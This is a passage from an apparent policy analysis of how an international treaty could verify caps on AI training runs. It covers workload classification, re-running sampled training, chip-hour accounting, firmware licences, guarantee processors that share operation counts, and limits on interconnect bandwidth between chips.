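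Even the ordinary error rate would be a problem in a busy data centre. If 3.06% applied to whole jobs, a provider with 10,000 honest jobs a day would have to investigate about 300 of them. The provider can adjust the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it will then miss more training. A long run gives the provider many chances to detect it, but these chances aren't independent, because a disguise that works on one chip for a minute will probably work on the next chip too.

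The classifier also doesn't measure the size of a run, which is what a cap limits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone may train a small model without approval, so detecting training isn't evidence of a violation. An authority could add up the hours a customer's chips spent training and ask for an explanation when the total approached the cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, lists workload classification only as a supplement because it is too coarse to settle a case.

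This assumes that the readings are genuine. A customer can't alter them, because the provider controls the machine, but someone who owns the chips can. Rahman and Tajdari say that the chips would then need tamper protection, signed readings and a way to prove that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. Scher and Thiergart think classification might become feasible against a state that is trying to deceive inspectors if the inspectors could briefly see the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the site itself.

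Another option is to measure the chips from outside. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip to record 17 models during training and inference, plus 25 other workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses 23.4 hours of recordings from 62 runs, some of which alternate between training and inference. An owner may start and stop undeclared work in the middle of declared work, and longer recordings can show this while separate five-second samples can't. Owners can't forge such measurements with software, but someone has to install and guard the probes. Both sets of recordings are also small, and the AI model in the second has only 168 million parameters.

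### Re-running a sample of the work

Reading a developer's code before a run doesn't show that the developer went on to use it. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could check this afterwards, using an approach similar to one Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and hands them over with the code and data. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the declared training from the earlier one in each pair, and compares the result with the later one. If the chips can securely record some of their own values during training, the repeated run has to match those as well.

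A re-run of the training won't exactly match the original even if the developer was honest, because the order in which chips add numbers can vary slightly and different chips round differently. The verifier has to either remove this variation, which may be expensive, or learn how large it normally is and look for bigger discrepancies. In some training experiments, the variation was small compared with the differences caused by cheating.

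Baker and colleagues don't recommend a sampling rate. If the developer divided its run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP into 1,000 segments and the verifier repeated ten, the verifier would redo 1% of the original computation, or 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in just under a week. The verifier would have a 94% chance of picking at least one false segment if a quarter of the segments were false, but only a 1% chance if one were.

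A cheat can arrange for only one segment to be false by joining the records of two different runs, so that the only impossible step is at the join. The remedy is a cheap test on every segment, such as checking whether the parameters changed by an unusually large amount. Some other tests that Baker and colleagues recommend would catch different lies:

- If the model has to start from random numbers that the verifier can check, the developer can't present a half-trained model as a new one. This also deals with the customer who moves a run from one cloud company to the next, provided that someone inspects the later jobs.
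- If the training data has to appear in a verifiably random order, the developer can't arrange it to produce parameters that it had already calculated elsewhere.
- A model usually remembers the data it saw most recently. A checkpoint that shows no sign of this probably came from different data.

Most of these tests come from a 2023 paper by Choi and co-authors, and researchers have tried them only in limited experiments. The tests are also poorly suited to reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix a random order in advance for data that the model writes during training, and this is a serious gap for reasoning models.

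The developer might also write a program that appears to train a model but actually copies in parameters stored among the data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring code in a standard form, with separate parts for running the model, calculating the gradients and updating the parameters. The verifier could then replace the gradient calculation with its own and see whether the result changed. A list of permitted techniques would make this easier, because inspectors would know what each part should look like.

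### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running the declared work can confirm that it happened, but can't reveal other work on the same chips. The verifier therefore has to compare the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work needed. Whether this comparison is precise enough depends heavily on the run cap.

A declared facility with 10,000 H100s would have 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a forbidden run could take as few as about 280,000 of those hours, so inspectors could rule one out only by accounting for more than 96% of the total. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would occupy the whole facility for nearly four months, so a much rougher count would be enough.

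Converting declared work into chip-hours is the hard part. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the quality of the software. If inspectors assume 40% and the operator secretly achieves 50%, a fifth of the hours credited to the declared work are available for other uses. In the example, that is up to 1.4 million chip-hours a month, enough for five forbidden runs. Inspectors can guard against this by assuming high utilisation, but then an honest operator with slower software will appear to be hiding something.

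An operator can also declare more work than its chips did. It could claim to have done the same job twice, include calculations in its code that the chips never performed, or declare inference whose answers it could predict with less computation. Inspectors could look for duplicates, search the code for unused steps and ask for the intermediate results behind some answers. Baker and colleagues consider the unused steps the hardest of these to detect.

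Power meters offer another check, since chips doing hidden work should draw more electricity than the declared jobs require. But a chip's power draw also depends on its temperature, clock speed and number format, so estimates of operations based on power have a margin of error. Precise measurements might require millions of sensors, one on every AI chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

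Baker and colleagues accept these errors because their plan is meant to oversee thousands of chips working for several months. They say that methods outside the chip suit agreements in which a small undeclared share of computing power isn't a major concern. The draft by Scher and colleagues is a much harder case, because a small unexplained share of a large facility's computing power is enough to exceed its cap.

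### When the government owns the cloud

Identity checks achieve nothing when the customer is a government that owns the cloud company. Inspectors then have to treat the company as a suspect.

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence for this situation: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. In their view, each could eventually verify compliance by itself, and a violator would have to defeat them all. But they also say that a state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems. Even recording the data between chips is difficult. A single recorder on a fast link could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples.

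The methods that depend on people are nearly ready to use. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, so a project of that size would have many potential informants. A government could have fewer by choosing a small, closely watched team. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer people than GPT-4 did, and AI systems that write code will reduce the number further.

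### Letting rivals see the work

Governments and companies have good reasons to resist these checks, because code, training data and parameters are among an AI developer's most valuable secrets. A run above the approval level would expose all of the code and data to an inspector from a rival power. Article IV forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the site, but they could still remember what they read. The list of permitted techniques reduces the damage, since an approved program should contain few methods that the technical body doesn't already know. The data would still be sensitive, and could include medical records, bank records or classified documents.

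Baker and colleagues suggest re-running work on a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides can secure. The verifier would supply and operate the computers and make sure that nobody has altered them. The developer's side would control the surrounding room, search people as they leave and let only the test results out, if necessary using a metal screen to block radio signals. Rival states would first have to build the cluster, which is largely why Scher and Thiergart consider re-running difficult.

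The cluster also needs suitable chips. A result may depend on the exact type of chip, so an American verifier might have to repeat a Chinese run on Chinese chips it suspects of having hidden functions. Instead, the verifier could ask the developer to convert the program for chips the verifier trusts and check that both versions give nearly the same answer.

Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring at military and intelligence data centres, because these sites are so sensitive. Governments would be unlikely to sign without such an exception, but these are also the sites where they could most easily hide a forbidden run.

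If the technical body can't get enough assurance about a facility, Article VII requires the operator to switch off its AI chips while inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility at one point. The operator would also lose the inference that the chips provide, so a government that wants to keep using the chips has a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors.

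## Chips that refuse work above a permitted scale

Inspectors who re-run a sample of the work can find a violation only after it has happened. Some researchers propose building the limit into the chips instead, so that a forbidden run stops automatically.

A single chip's operation count does not show the size of a run, because developers spread large runs over many chips. In a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, each chip performs 10^21 FLOP, which takes about 12 days at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. Figures below assume the same precision and utilisation unless stated otherwise. A chip that spends 12 days answering users' questions performs the same number of operations. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so measurements from one chip may not distinguish them. A chip programmed to stop when its own count reached 10^24 FLOP would run for 32 years before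 stopping.

A chip can enforce a run cap only if it receives a trustworthy figure for how much computation the other chips in the run have done. The designs that need the least new hardware don't provide that figure.

### A licence for each chip

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to limit existing chips by changing only their firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. Petrie designed the method for American export controls, but a treaty body could use it too.

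Each firmware licence is a small file that names one chip, states how many clock cycles the chip may use and includes a unique number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that times a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one.

When the chip starts, the firmware looks for an unused licence. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence's number is higher than any earlier one, so that an owner can't use the same licence twice. The firmware then records the number, adds the licence's allowance of cycles to a meter and lets the chip work. The meter counts down with every cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip stops calculating until it gets a new licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last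 an H100 about a week.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to withhold its next licence. The owner controls what reaches the chip, so they could block a regulator's order to stop. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can collect licences by any route, including email.

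Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can already count them and they correspond closely to time. Like chip-hours, they don't show how many FLOP a chip performed, so a regulator would have to assume it ran at top speed. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari (2026) reports that the H100 has FLOP counters. But NVIDIA designed them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

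The length of a licence is a compromise between saving memory on the chip and being able to stop violations quickly. The firmware has to record used licences somewhere the owner can't alter, and Petrie suggests using spare write-once memory on the chip, which may have only tens or hundreds of bits left. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last about two years with weekly licences and eight years with monthly ones. But with monthly licences, a regulator who discovered a violation might have to wait a month for the chips to stop. Owners could lengthen the wait by saving up licences, so Petrie would have chips prove that they had used the old ones before the regulator issued more.

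Licences are most useful against chips that inspectors can't find. Anyone who smuggled a chip out of a declared facility would have to keep applying for licences under a false description, and the regulator would stop issuing them once an inspector noticed that the chip was missing. The smuggler could still use whatever allowance remained on the last licence. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s with a week's allowance could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is six times a cap of 10^24 but only 6% of a cap of 10^26.

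Petrie accepts that a firmware licence can't withstand every physical attack, but he expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. His *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger version that would build thousands of small security blocks into new chips, each checking separately for permission. Ansari notes that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat blocks all over the chip instead of one check in the firmware, although the blocks would still measure only their own chip.

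### What 10,000 licences allow

According to Ansari, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes tamper-proof FLOP caps that halt a chip at a set threshold. Suppose an authority used such caps on 10,000 H100s to prevent any run above 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the results of three possible allowances.

| Allowance per chip (FLOP) | Time to use it | Largest run on all 10,000 chips (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP |
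|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 28 hours | 10^24 | 10,000 |
| 10^21 | 12 days | 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 10^22 | 117 days | 10^26 | 100 |

If each of the 10,000 chips has an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, the owner could train one model with 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the cap. The owner could also train ten models with 10^24 FLOP each, or train nothing and answer prompts for 12 days. In every case all the meters would read zero at the end, so nobody could tell from them whether the owner had exceeded the cap.

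Only the smallest allowance keeps each run within the cap, and only until the authority renews it. When the licences run out, the owner can save the model's parameters and continue training under the next set. After ten licences of 28 hours, the chips could have put 10^25 FLOP into one model. To prevent this, the authority would have to make 10^20 FLOP each chip's lifetime allowance, which would permanently stop a chip on its second day of work even if it could have run for years.

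Separate licences therefore work like a hardware ceiling that also meters use. They limit a party's total computation, and any total large enough to serve the public is also large enough for many forbidden training runs.

An authority could make renewal depend on what the chips did under the last licence. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest combining firmware licences with software that keeps a verifiable record of each job. The operator would send evidence to auditors, and the authority would issue new licences only if the evidence was satisfactory. This would let the authority enforce the checks that inspectors already make, and it would need no new hardware.

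Weekly licences work better when the cap on training runs is high. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 chips need 117 days to reach it, so auditors get about 16 chances to notice a forbidden run. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, the same chips could finish a forbidden run in 28 hours, before the first licence expires.

### Passing the count between chips

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would let chips share a trustworthy count. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed case with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data, sign records of the chip's work and block any operation that broke a rule.

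Petrie and Aarne describe how the processors could measure a shared run. Each processor starts from zero when its chip powers up, then keeps a list of every chip whose work could have affected the data it holds, with the number of operations each has performed. Whenever a chip sends data, its processor sends the list as well. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list and, for chips on both lists, keeps the higher number.

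Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip's processor kept only a running total, chip A's would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, chip A's processor records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which makes 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, a small addition to the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

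Once each processor has this total, it can block the operation that would take a run past the cap. A run using all 10,000 chips in the earlier example would stop after 28 hours, even if their licences had not run out. Two runs on separate halves of the chips would have separate totals unless data passed between them.

The simple version of this method counts all the computation a chip has done since it powered up, including inference. Suppose 72 connected chips served a model whose training had taken 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Their total would reach 10^24 after about 16 days without any further training. The chips would need a way to distinguish inference from training, or operators would have to restart them regularly and reload the model with its original count.

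### Work done somewhere else

A developer could also stop a run just below the cap, save the parameters and load them into a new run as if they were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could inspect incoming data and certify that people had produced it, or that the processors could accept large amounts of data only after a delay. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months before each restart, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach a total of 10^27 FLOP.

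The delay does not affect models that are already public. Anyone could load an open model released more than three months earlier, and its training would not count toward the cap. The audit could catch this, but auditors would have to check samples from developers' enormous collections of training text, and they often couldn't tell whether a person had written a sample.

The count includes every operation that could have influenced the result, so it is closer to Aguirre's rule in *Keep the Future Human* than to the narrower one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Petrie and Aarne note that the count may miss work that a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts at writing out the reasoning for a problem.

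A developer could also train several models separately, each within the cap, and combine them into one system that sends each question to the model best able to answer it. Petrie and colleagues concede that the processors would have no straightforward way to detect this. They expect such a system to perform worse than one large model, and suggest that regulators look for many similar runs at the same time. That would require developers to report their runs.

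David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEGs was that chips could enforce agreed rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged this infeasible for the first versions. Nobody could justify trusting an untested device that much, so inspectors would have to examine some of the chips, which would require a register. FlexHEGs would therefore make a run cap easier to enforce but wouldn't replace the hardware count.

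Instead of blocking work, the processors could issue signed statements, such as that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or any code. If a data centre's statements accounted for all of its computing capacity, including the time its chips were idle, inspectors could rule out a hidden run on those chips without having to guess how efficiently the operator's software used them.

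### Who can change the rules

A guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of the parties had signed them, such as five out of seven states. The parties could require fewer signatures to change one number, such as the size of the cap, than to install a new program. To make sure owners installed the changes, the chips would stop working if they went too long without an update. Petrie and colleagues suggest three months as an example. A group of 10,000 H100s performs almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so owners who delayed the update could exceed a new, lower cap before their chips enforced it.

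If an update needs only a few signatures, a handful of states can impose rules on the rest. If it needs nearly all of them, one or two states can block it, and other countries' chips could then stop working. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China each a veto over individual runs. If both also had to sign every update, either could in time shut down the other's AI industry along with its own.

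To reduce this danger, chips could fall back on a basic set of rules when an update doesn't arrive. Small clusters could then keep working, as could any chip running a model the authorities had already approved as safe. But owners would not need to install changes to these rules, so the parties could not reliably correct a mistake in them.

A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without guarantee processors, so the parties would still have to monitor chip factories.

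### Keys and sealed cases

All these designs depend on keeping some keys secret. Someone who obtained the regulator's key could write licences for any chip. The chip maker has a separate key for signing firmware, and anyone who obtained that could remove the licence check. To guard against theft of the regulator's key, Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, so that stealing one key would not be enough. A theft would do more damage if the same key also protected other safeguards, such as the location checks. Petrie also wants regulators rather than chip makers to decide who gets a licence, because a company might approve applications to avoid upsetting its customers.

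Each chip also has its own key for signing records. Under a simple licence system, an owner who broke into one chip would gain the use of only that chip. With shared counts, one compromised chip might do much more damage, because it could attach a falsely low count to a finished set of parameters and every uncompromised chip would accept that count. Auditors could guard against this by demanding records from all of a facility's chips and looking for missing hours.

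The case therefore has to protect the key even when the owner has the chip in a workshop. A fine mesh of wires in its wall could detect a hole, and the device would then erase its keys. It could also disable the chip permanently by burning out microscopic fuses or discharging stored electricity into it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. Where inspectors visit regularly, a simpler case that shows signs of tampering may be enough, and Petrie and Aarne expect engineers could develop one sooner.

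Manufacturers already sell sealed devices that protect cryptographic keys for banking and other uses, but AI chips are harder to enclose because a single NVIDIA B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat. A case around a whole rack would be easier to design, but technicians would have to open it for repairs. At the yearly replacement rate of 0.45% that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a sealed rack of 72 chips would lose one about every three years. Its makers could include a few spare chips, but other parts would also fail.

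Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably break into the best chip enclosures available today, but they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters much more under a high cap, because a state would need about 130 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in three months and about 130,000 to reach 10^27. An attack that took skilled technicians a day per chip would be practical for 130 chips but nearly hopeless for 130,000. A firmware flaw would help equally with both runs, because an attacker could exploit it on every chip with almost no extra work.

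Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about such flaws because they found that makers of high-performance chips, including AI chips, mostly neglect important security practices, such as inviting leading outside experts to attack their designs. If a security feature had a defect that an update couldn't fix, the parties might have to replace millions of expensive chips.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter and its objection to kill switches

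In February 2021, NVIDIA announced a graphics card with a limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. The first version of the limiter failed within a month, and miners had fully defeated its successors by mid-2022.

The mining limiter had to recognise one kind of work among many. Petrie expects a firmware licence to be simpler because it only needs to turn a chip on or off. A run cap is closer to the limiter in this respect, since the chips have to separate training from inference or count both. No inspectors checked the mining cards and miners faced no treaty penalties, so the comparison is imperfect. But a government trying to build a forbidden model would have far more money and skill than a cryptocurrency miner.

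NVIDIA now opposes hardware controls that could disable its chips. In August 2025 it published a post by its employee David Reber Jr., *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and the government's access made people distrust the technology.

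Part of this objection doesn't apply to licences. Reber criticises controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but every owner would know about a licensing system, even if some had not agreed to it. His warning about single points of failure is stronger. NVIDIA's chips are also in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, and a stolen key or a regulator's broken server could stop many machines at once. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends using the controls mainly on data-centre chips, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

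NVIDIA also had to reassure customers in China, because the Cyberspace Administration of China had just accused it of building kill switches and tracking features into its chips (Heise, *Nvidia's response to China*). A treaty would face the same suspicion, since no major power will want to depend on chips that a rival can switch off. Petrie and colleagues try to address this by making the whole design public and requiring several states to approve any change, but the Chinese government would still have to believe that the finished chips matched the published design.

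### How soon such chips could exist

The estimates differ mainly because they assume different opponents. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chip maker could produce a trial version of firmware licensing in about three months and a sturdier one in six, and deploy it within a year. He based this on public documents suggesting that the H100 already had the necessary features, including a start-up check that blocks altered firmware.

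In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough to use against people trying to defeat it. Ansari, drawing on the same research, adds another four years for such chips to become widespread. If the companies started now, that would happen between 2032 and 2034.

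Others have since been more doubtful about how ready the technology is. Ansari cites a study by Barnett and his co-authors, who rated on-chip mechanisms as having "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes existed. In April 2026, Ansari likewise classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but still in need of research.

Developers have built some of the parts such chips would need. NVIDIA's confidential computing encrypts work on a chip and can produce signed evidence of the software it loaded. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described it as covering only one server at a time, and NVIDIA did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne also mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed readings of a chip's power use. Those readings could help check an operator's account of its work, but the prototype is far from a processor that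 can total a run's computation across thousands of chips and stop the run.

Petrie and Aarne think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version without chip makers' help. If it were easy to fit to current hardware, deployment could follow in two to four years. They wanted it ready by 2027, so that companies could include it in the data centres they planned to build before 2030. A version that chip makers designed into their chips would take one to four years to reach all the leading chip models. They estimate that developers of the most advanced AI would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop relying on older chips.

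Older chips keep working after the leading companies stop using them. This hardly matters under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because a secret run above it would need a very large number of them. But 1,000 old H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within two weeks, so under a low cap, chips without guarantee processors would remain a threat until they wore out or inspectors collected them.

Firmware licences could cover some of these chips sooner, because a chip maker can send the update to machines it has already sold. Petrie suggests that governments require owners to install it, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Each chip could then send the regulator proof that it has the new firmware and cannot return to the old one. These incentives might work on a cloud company that expects to buy new hardware every year, but a government with a hidden stock would have no reason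 to install the update and could keep using the firmware that came with the chips.

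## Limits on the connections between chips

An interconnect limit caps how fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that an owner can't combine the groups for one large training run. This design is simpler than guarantee processors, which would use the traffic between chips to pass along a count of operations. With an interconnect limit, nobody has to count operations or recognise what the chips are computing.

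Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the best-known version of this limit in 2024 and called it a "fixed set". A small number of chips form a pod and exchange data at full speed with each other but very slowly with anything outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips whose outside link can carry the tokens in prompts and replies but not gradients. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors had physical access to the site.

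*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit connections between chips. In the first, each chip would accept connections only from other chips in its pod, and would stop working if it detected altered firmware or extra chips. The second is an adjustable cap, under which chips would identify one another cryptographically and each could communicate with only a set number of others. A regulator could raise that number for a company with permission to train, but an attacker might try to forge the instruction that raises it.

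Closed pods are harder to repair. At the normal failure rate, a country with a million chips would replace about 12 a day, and each replacement has to join a pod designed to reject outside chips. O'Gara and colleagues list how to do this securely as an open question.

### Why training needs far more traffic

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across dozens or hundreds. Those chips exchange a great deal of data in both training and inference. In ordinary training, many copies of the model also have to combine their gradients after every step, but copies that serve users don't need to communicate with each other, because one person's answer doesn't depend on another's. Limiting the connections between copies therefore obstructs training but hardly affects inference.

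Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each parameter has one gradient, which takes two bytes in 16-bit precision, so a full set is about 1.34 terabytes (TB). Every copy of the model has to send and receive a full set at each step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the traffic is about 270 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in both directions combined.

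For inference, they assume that a chip handles at most about 10,000 tokens a second and that each token takes two bytes. A pod of 72 chips would then need 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s) of bandwidth, almost 200,000 times less than training needs.

At a limit of 1 MB/s, a single exchange of gradients would take about 15 days. A three-month run with a step every ten seconds has nearly 800,000 steps, so if every step had to wait for an exchange, the run would take more than 30,000 years. A developer would exchange updates less often, but to keep the chips busy even half the time, each pod would still have to work alone for about 15 days between exchanges, or about 134,000 steps. Confidence in the limit therefore depends on the evidence that training fails when pods work alone for that long.

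Choosing the limit is harder than the size of the difference suggests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second. Ten megabits per second is 1.25 MB/s, slightly less than their own estimate for a busy 72-chip pod. An authority could allow 10 MB/s to leave room for heavy use, but an exchange would then take a day and a half instead of 15 days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes fixed sets among its tools, but argues that bandwidth varies too much between systems to be the trigger for a pause and prefers FLOP or FLOP/s.

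### An experiment with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026 on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An ordinary 100-gigabit network cable joined the servers, each of which had two A100 chips. A small program on each server recorded that server's traffic every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly compared five-minute averages.

For ordinary training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and a smaller model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. For inference, they used a 70-billion-parameter model to write text, and two others to generate images and five-second videos.

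To simulate cheating, the researchers also trained Llama 3.1 with DiLoCo, the best-known method of low-communication training. Two servers each trained their own copy of the model for 500 steps before combining the changes.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s, continuously |
| Low-communication training | Nothing for long periods, then bursts of 0.15–0.2 GB/s |
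| Text inference | About 0.00001 GB/s (10 kB/s) |
| Image generation | Peaks near 0.0007 GB/s (700 kB/s) |
| Video generation | Short bursts, with less traffic overall than images |

A picture contains far more data than a paragraph, so a limit designed for text might have blocked honest image services. It didn't, but the margin was small. With one request every two seconds, traffic peaked at 70% of the 1 MB/s threshold. Videos are larger still, but they take so long to compute that the servers send less data per minute.

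Low-communication training reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitoring still flagged the training because its bursts were at least 150 times the threshold. A second alarm went off whenever more than 2 GB crossed the link in an hour.

The result is weaker if the authority wants to prevent training, not just detect it. At 1 MB/s, the ordinary run would have needed about 116 days to move its 10 TB, but the low-communication run could have moved its 100 GB in 28 hours. Without a limit, the ordinary run's traffic would have taken about an hour and a half, so the cheat would have lost about a day. If the cheat had spread the same 100 GB evenly over a little more than two days, neither alarm would have gone off. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their attempt naive and did not try smoothing the traffic.

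A larger model would be much harder to train this way, because the size of each exchange grows with the number of parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 84 times as many parameters as the model in the test. A run on four chips therefore can't show whether low-communication training would make it possible to train a dangerous model despite the limit.

### Loading models, and training that needs little traffic

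The biggest weakness of the prototype is that the monitoring program ran on the owner's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" because the owner could alter the figures before anyone else saw them. It also recorded traffic only on the main network card and the links inside each server, so it would have missed data that left by another port. They suggest the program as a voluntary measure within one country, where a company could install it with a couple of person-weeks of work, but it would prove very little if the owner were a rival government.

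The chips and models were also unlike those in a modern data centre. The chips inside each server exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, compared with about 600 GB/s in a well-equipped A100 server. Each model fitted on one or two chips, whereas commercial services spread a model over many servers. The slow boundary would then have to enclose the whole pod, and the traffic across it might differ. The researchers did not test research experiments, uses outside AI such as weather simulation, or common ways of speeding up inference.

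Even honest inference breaks the limit when it begins, because the chips have to load the model first. DeepSeek-R1's parameters take up the same 1.34 TB as its gradients in 16-bit precision, so a link that needs 15 days for one gradient exchange also needs 15 days to load the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, judging traffic by its average over a longer period, or loading models from a server that the verifier trusts and has checked.

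Loading only sends data into the pod, whereas training also has to send updates out. An authority could therefore allow large transfers in while still limiting transfers out. AI companies already have a reason to accept a limit on transfers out, because it makes models slower to steal. Anthropic, for example, uses bandwidth limits to help protect its models' parameters from theft.

If pods may load new models, a developer could still use many of them for reinforcement learning. Most of the computation can go into generating attempts at tasks, and these are only text, which the link has to let through. A hundred pods could send their attempts to a single pod, which would update the parameters and return them as a "new model". Inspectors could slow this down by limiting how often a pod may load a model, but developers also update models for ordinary reasons.

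Training only part of a model is another way to reduce traffic. LoRA, for example, adjusts only a small set of numbers. If those numbers equaled 1% of DeepSeek-R1's parameters, an exchange would be about 13 GB and take less than four hours at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both methods for later work and warn that the limit may not be effective against them. These methods are most useful for improving an existing model, so the interconnect limit would support a cap on pre-training much better than MIRI's proposed cap on post-training.

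### Building the limit into hardware

A hardware limiter can slow traffic directly, without relying on the owner to report that traffic. In 2026 the hardware firm Amodo prototyped one using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. The prototype limited the bandwidth of each tray, a removable unit of a server rack that holds a few chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see Amodo's project as complementary to their own, because Amodo's shows that a limiter can work in hardware and theirs shows roughly where to set the limit.

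A verifier would still need to know that the owner had not reprogrammed the cards or run a cable around them. The cards also sit on the ordinary network, so data on the dedicated links that join chips directly would not pass through them, and someone has to check where those links end.

Amodo's work seems to be at an early stage. According to the description of *Fides*, an open-source testbed for similar checks, an Amodo status report listed "New TAP types & bandwidth limits" as not started. This account is second-hand, and the status report may be older than the prototype.

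Encryption could give a regulator firmer control. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips encrypt everything they send each other, so that two chips can work together only if a regulator has given them matching keys. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its connection to the host computer, but they think chips would probably need similar hardware for their direct links to one another. Chip makers may add it anyway, to protect customers' models from theft.

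Any such limit has a weakness that single-chip licences do not. If one compromised device in each pod can exchange data quickly with those in other pods, these devices can pass gradients between pods for all the uncompromised chips. Eight pods of 128 chips working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 11 days, and the owner would have to compromise perhaps eight devices instead of 1,024. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that data could travel from chip to chip through the host computers, though more slowly than over direct links, and suggest adding delay to that route.

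Inspectors could combine the limit with network taps, which copy the traffic itself rather than only measuring its volume. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway where a data centre connects to the outside world. The gateway would capture all traffic in and out and store a timestamped fingerprint of it. If challenged, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints.

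Slow links make this kind of recording much cheaper. At 1 MB/s, a one-terabyte drive would take more than 11 days to fill, compared with 10 seconds or less on a fast link, so inspectors could store all the data that entered or left a pod.

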